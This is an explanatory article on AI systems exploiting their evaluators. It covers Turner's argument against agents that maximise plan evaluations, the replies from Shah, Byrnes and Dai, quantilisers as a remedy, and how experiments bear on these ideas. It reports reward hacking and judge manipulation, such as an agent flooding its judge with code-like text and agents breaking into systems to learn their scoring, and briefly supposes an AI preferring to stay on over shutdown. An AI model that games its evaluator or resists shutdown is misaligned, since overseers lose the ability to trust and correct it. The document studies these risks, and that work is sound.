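Some exploits are easier to detect than to prevent. Kramár and colleagues recommend starting with a small run and tracking measures that the search does not optimise. If the optimised score rises while the other measures lag behind, something is probably wrong with the evaluator, though the gap alone is not enough to identify the problem. The method fails if the exploit also raises the other measures.

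Another option is to have a judge compare candidates side by side. Buvanesh and colleagues did this but did not test it against exploits. It would offer little protection once every candidate in the pool shared the same exploit.

### How common exploits are

Case reports can establish that exploits happen in working systems, and the more detailed ones show how, but they cannot show how often. Bäuerle and colleagues call exploits frequent, and Kramár and colleagues call surprising failures common, but neither paper gives a count. Bäuerle and colleagues logged all the experiments, so they might have been able to produce one. Collections such as *AI Finds A Way* select surprising cases, and nobody knows how many uneventful runs took place for each one.

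The known cases are also unusually easy to notice. The cache policies scored exactly as well as no compression, the test prompts crashed servers, and the circle packings had impossible totals. A cache policy that exceeded its budget by a tenth might have looked like a modest improvement and been published. Exploits that look like success go unreported because nobody recognises them, so the documented cases probably make exploits seem cruder than they usually are. Estimating how often exploits occur would require auditing a fixed set of runs, including those with believable scores.

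## The argument against building planners that maximise an evaluation

When a search exploits its evaluator, developers can usually repair the evaluator and start again. In a series of essays in 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that this will not work with very capable planners, and that nobody should build an agent that aims to have its plans rated highly. The argument is conceptual, but it rests on claims about evaluators and search that experiments can partly test.

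### The argument

Turner's main example is an AI meant to produce diamonds. One part of it, the actor, proposes plans. Another, the grader, is an evaluator that predicts how many diamonds each plan would yield. The argument in *Don’t align agents to evaluations of plans* (Turner, 2022) and its companion essays has four steps:

1. An agent that aims at a high evaluation wants whichever plan gets the highest one, whether or not that plan produces diamonds.
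2. Any evaluator that people can realistically build will greatly overrate some plans.
3. A strong enough search through a rich enough space of plans will find some of them.
4. Such an agent therefore works against its evaluator, however well the evaluator's designers meant.

The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. With ten possible actions at each of twenty steps there are 10²⁰ plans, so an evaluator that badly overrates only one plan in a trillion still overrates a hundred million of them. Turner imagines a very careful evaluator, a group of enhanced humans who spend 5,000 years considering how many diamonds a plan would produce. He expects that some long sequence of actions would impair their judgement and make them write down a huge number. Wei Dai replied that a sensible evaluator would spend the first 4,999 years improving its own judgement and then refuse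 to look at any plan it could not assess safely. Turner answered that this works only if the whole procedure is perfectly robust.

Even if the evaluator were a purely mathematical function, with no computer to tamper with, the agent would still look for inputs on which it is wrong. This is an extreme case of the optimiser's curse, the tendency of the option with the highest estimate to be one whose estimate is too high. The usual remedy is to discount high estimates according to how noisy they are, as the formula for normally distributed errors does. But the discount is reliable only if the assumptions about the noise hold, and a wide search will also find cases where they fail.

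Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against a planner as intelligent as the actor, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator is somewhat more intelligent than the actor. He made an exception for an evaluator that gives a perfect score to a single listed plan and zero to everything else. A planner cannot fool this evaluator, but it is useless for finding plans that people could not have written themselves.

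### Valuing the outcome or the evaluation

Turner illustrates the alternative with two imaginary children whose mother wants them to work hard and behave well at school. Value-child cares about working hard and behaving well, while evaluation-child cares about doing whatever the mother would evaluate as hard work and good behaviour.

At first the two children act alike. As evaluation-child learns more about the mother, he notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher and that she unknowingly rates plans a little higher if they involve being near the teacher. So he puts slightly less effort into his work and more into being near the gym. If he became vastly more intelligent, he might discover that drawing certain scribbles on a blackboard with his head tilted at the right angle would get a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. Value-child has no reason to look for such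 plans, because they do not involve working hard.

Value-child can still make mistakes. A commenter called tailcalled suggested that value-child might read some popular neuroscience, decide that brain surgery would make him more hard-working, ask a friend to operate, and die. Turner agreed that this could happen, but he thinks value-child wants to avoid such errors, whereas evaluation-child is looking for them.

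Turner accepts some uses of scores. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day and picks the one that sounds most fun is using an evaluator, but their aim is to have fun. If their aim were to find the plan that sounds most fun, a plan that fooled them about how the day would go would do just as well. He also accepts scores used in training, because they shape what an agent does without necessarily becoming its aim. In an example from one participant in the discussion, people rate a simulated robot's attempts at a backflip. The trained robot may do backflips without trying to predict or raise anyone's rating.

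Turner's sketch of a better planner also uses scores. In *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* (Turner, 2022), the program starts with an empty plan and samples five modifications. It adopts the first that it predicts will lead to more diamonds, and repeats this until it finds no improvement. On its own, this is very close to an evolutionary search with a learned evaluator, and it could build on overrated changes in the same way. Turner relies on reflection to prevent this. The agent would foresee that some ways of searching tend to produce plans that fool it, and it would avoid those searches because fooling itself yields fewer diamonds. He says the sketch leaves a lot out, and the most important omission is the agent's ability to foresee its own errors.

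### Shah's reply

In the discussion of *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, called the argument important but rejected its conclusion. He argued that any AI capable enough to be very useful must select its actions strongly for some target. If that target is slightly wrong, the results will be bad, whether it is an evaluator's output or a value inside the agent. Shah's example is an "almost-value-child", whose values are slightly wrong. The child values challenging things that require hard work, and so takes harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, a developer could mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones, reward the plan that made them, and end up with an agent that values pictures. Shah objects that Turner considers errors in the evaluator but not errors in the agent's values.

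Turner replied that the two designs fail differently. Even if the grader truly cares about diamonds and the actor works exactly as intended, the resulting agent seeks high grades rather than diamonds, whereas an agent that values diamonds will make them. He added that values need not be perfect. One student may care slightly more about grades and another slightly more about learning, yet both will probably do well at school, because their values guide the search for plans and are not what the search maximises.

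Shah worried that an agent whose value points at the wrong thing will pursue that thing with all its ability. He did not dispute that a value can survive small changes. He also thought that an evaluator with errors could be good enough if the agent was unable to exploit them. Turner identifies a pressure that exists only in agents that aim at evaluations, but he does not establish how often developers would instil the wrong values, which also matters when choosing between the designs.

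They also disagreed about how much protection comes from considering only a few plans. Turner pointed out that people usually consider two or three, which leaves little room for an extreme error. Shah answered that those few plans are not random, so it matters how the agent came up with them. They could resemble plans that people have already tried, which would be safer for a while, but eventually people will want new ones. They could come from a safe subset, but someone would have to define that subset and explain why the agent would stay within it. The agent's values could generate them, which brings back the problem of wrong values. Or they may be only weakly selected, in which case the agent is probably not very capable.

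Shah's point applies to language models. The *Gaia2* agent learned in training to overwhelm its judge with code-like text, which made such messages probable without any need to compare thousands of them when it answered. A developer who sampled one answer, or the best of four, would so have had little protection.

Shah thought one advantage of an agent that consults an evaluator is that it lets people change their minds. If they do not know whether they prefer diamonds or sapphires, the evaluator can give the highest rating to a plan that helps them decide. An agent trained to value diamonds does not allow for a change of mind unless its developers also taught it to defer to people.

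### Other replies

Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, thought Turner's case was really against simple, fixed evaluators applied to an enormous range of plans. An evaluator could instead combine a billion learned patterns, so that losing a few would hardly matter, and developers could keep updating it. Byrnes also argued that giving an agent its own values removes the conflict only if one ignores the programmer. If the programmer and the agent understand "diamonds" differently, the agent may find a plan that it considers a brilliant way to make diamonds but the programmer considers an exploit.

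After they talked, Turner attributed the apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing, and clarified that he objects to agents that optimise only or mainly the evaluator's output. This answers the objection that a planner may contain an evaluator. He answered the objection about different understandings of the goal separately, arguing that a child who likes mocha, and whose parent likes latte, is not searching for ways in which their tastes differ. He conceded that an AI that values paperclips would systematically choose plans that are bad for people who value love, but said, correctly, that this is not an optimiser's curse.

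Turner thinks that checking a plan is no longer easier than devising one when the planner knows how the evaluator works and designs its plans to deceive it. In that case, improving the evaluator along with the planner would not obviously favour the evaluator.

Dai also argued that people don't usually set out to fool themselves, yet some adopt destructive ideologies while honestly trying to answer hard questions. A very capable AI might have to do as much searching as a whole society, and so encounter as many dangerous ideas. Turner said the examples had raised his estimate of how common dangerous thoughts are, but did not affect his case against agents that look for them on purpose.

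Another commenter, replying to *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, accepted Turner's account of values only for young or unreflective agents. In the commenter's example, value-child has to study alone on a tropical island with a grandmother who bakes cakes and never disciplines him. The habits that kept him working at school no longer apply, so he has to make "working hard" an explicit goal and plan for it. The commenter expects Goodhart's law to apply again at that point, because an explicit goal can be maximised. A kind person might likewise condense many separate habits of kindness into one abstract principle and do harm in its name. A respondent questioned whether making a goal explicit changes much, because the same learned habits would still determine when the agent adopts the goal and how it acts on it.

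### Quantilisers

A milder remedy keeps the evaluator but limits how strongly the agent optimises its score. *New paper* (2015), from MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, announced such a proposal by Jessica Taylor, a researcher there. Its example of the problem is a program that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market, even if it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantiliser, starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those people take in the same situation. It ranks the actions by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and draws one at random from that part.

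Let p(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution and c(a) the harm it does, which is never below zero. The quantiliser chooses each action in the top fraction with probability p(a)/q and never chooses the others. Its expected harm is therefore

Σ (p(a)/q) · c(a), over the top fraction, ≤ (1/q) · Σ p(a) · c(a), over all actions.

At q = 0.01, the expected harm is at most 100 times that of the trusted distribution. If the trusted actions cause a disaster once in a million decisions, the quantiliser causes one at most once in 10,000, even if every disastrous action has a perfect score. Nobody has to know in advance which actions are harmful. Taylor also showed that no other method can achieve a higher expected proxy score with the same guarantee against every possible harm. The guarantee requires that no action become more than 1/q times as probable as it is under the trusted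 distribution, and the quantiliser raises the highest-scoring actions to exactly that limit.

A program can approximate a quantiliser by sampling from a language model. If it draws N answers, keeps the m with the highest scores and returns one of those at random, no answer becomes more than N/m times as probable as it was under the model. Best-of-n is the case in which m = 1. Suppose the model writes an exploit with a perfect score once in a million samples. Best-of-10,000 would return it about 1% of the time, and a random choice from the top 100 of 10,000 about 0.01% of the time. Best-of-100 also makes no answer more than 100 times as probable, but if scores are normally distributed, its choice averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.67 for a quantiliser with q = 0.01. Approximating that quantiliser takes many more samples.

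Some ways of adding randomness to a choice have no such cap. When a commenter suggested that planners choose actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with estimated value, Dai objected that this changes little when the estimates are far apart. An AI that assigns a vastly higher value to staying on than to shutting down would still almost always stay on.

The guarantee has several costs and conditions:

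- **Rare solutions stay rare.** If the trusted distribution contains an excellent plan with a probability of one in a billion, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 finds it at most once in ten million decisions. For a problem like the cap sets, where the evaluator is exact, this restraint would only prevent discoveries.
- **The distribution must deserve trust.** If its actions cause a disaster once in 1,000 decisions, the bound at q = 0.01 is 10%. Turner asks where a suitable distribution and threshold would come from, and doubts that any threshold would work if every possible plan started out equally likely.
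- **Benefits must not offset harms.** Suppose half the trusted actions do great good and the other half do equally great harm. The average harm is zero, but a quantiliser might select only the harmful half. The bound therefore has to count harms separately.
- **The factor can multiply.** If an agent quantilises each of several successive decisions, the caps multiply, as in a step-by-step search. Quantilising over complete plans would avoid this, but the agent would have to commit to a whole plan at once.

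Sampling from an existing model requires no further training, but it is less clear how to build a single agent that plans this way internally. A contributor to a discussion in Forethought's newsletter called training a quantiliser an open problem. Developers could rank people's demonstrations of a task by proxy score and train a model to imitate only the best tenth. The model would stay close to human behaviour if it imitated accurately.

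### How the premises fare in experiments

In best-of-n and most tree searches, the surrounding program maximises the score, and the language model that writes the candidates need not aim to. The program's maximising is enough to produce exploits, such as the cache policies that kept every token. Most of the evidence therefore supports Turner's warning about maximising an evaluation, but little of it concerns agents that want a high evaluation. The agents that broke into Hugging Face are closer to the kind he describes, because METR found that they seemed to want to know how the evaluation scored them.

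*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes when a main system is likely to exploit a helper system. The risk is higher when the main system trains on the helper's output or understands its own situation, and it grows with the main system's ability and computing resources. The risk is lower when the main system's goal has little to do with the helper's output, for example when the helper is a tool that inspects the main system's internal workings. By this account, the evaluator in a search is at high risk of being exploited, because the search directly optimises the evaluator's output.

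The claim that every realistic evaluator overrates some plans is well supported for learned evaluators. Reward models, judges and KataGo's network all had such errors, and retraining has not made KataGo secure. But the claim is too broad for formal checks. AlphaProof found proofs that nobody had given it, and more search did not make Lean accept invalid ones. The important difference is that, if the formal statement is right, a proof's validity depends only on the proof, whereas the number of diamonds a plan produces depends on the outside world, which the evaluator has to predict.

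Whether a search finds the evaluator's errors depends on the search's strength and on what the generator tends to write. Best-of-n with a good reward model can still help at thousands of samples, and KataGo's blind spot went unexploited for years, but evolutionary searches have sometimes found flaws within a few hundred candidates. These searches all cover a tiny fraction of the possible outputs, so they cannot confirm what an almost unlimited search would find. They show, however, that a search can find serious errors long before it is exhaustive.

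The most alarming part of the argument is about planners that understand their evaluators well enough to design plans against them. In the experiments, over-optimisation usually produced a wrong answer or a worthless program, not a plan to manipulate the people judging it. Turner's proposed alternative is untested, because none of these experiments compared an agent that values an outcome with an equally capable one that values the evaluation of that outcome. This comparison would be hard to set up, since the two agents would behave alike until the second found an error in its evaluator worth exploiting.
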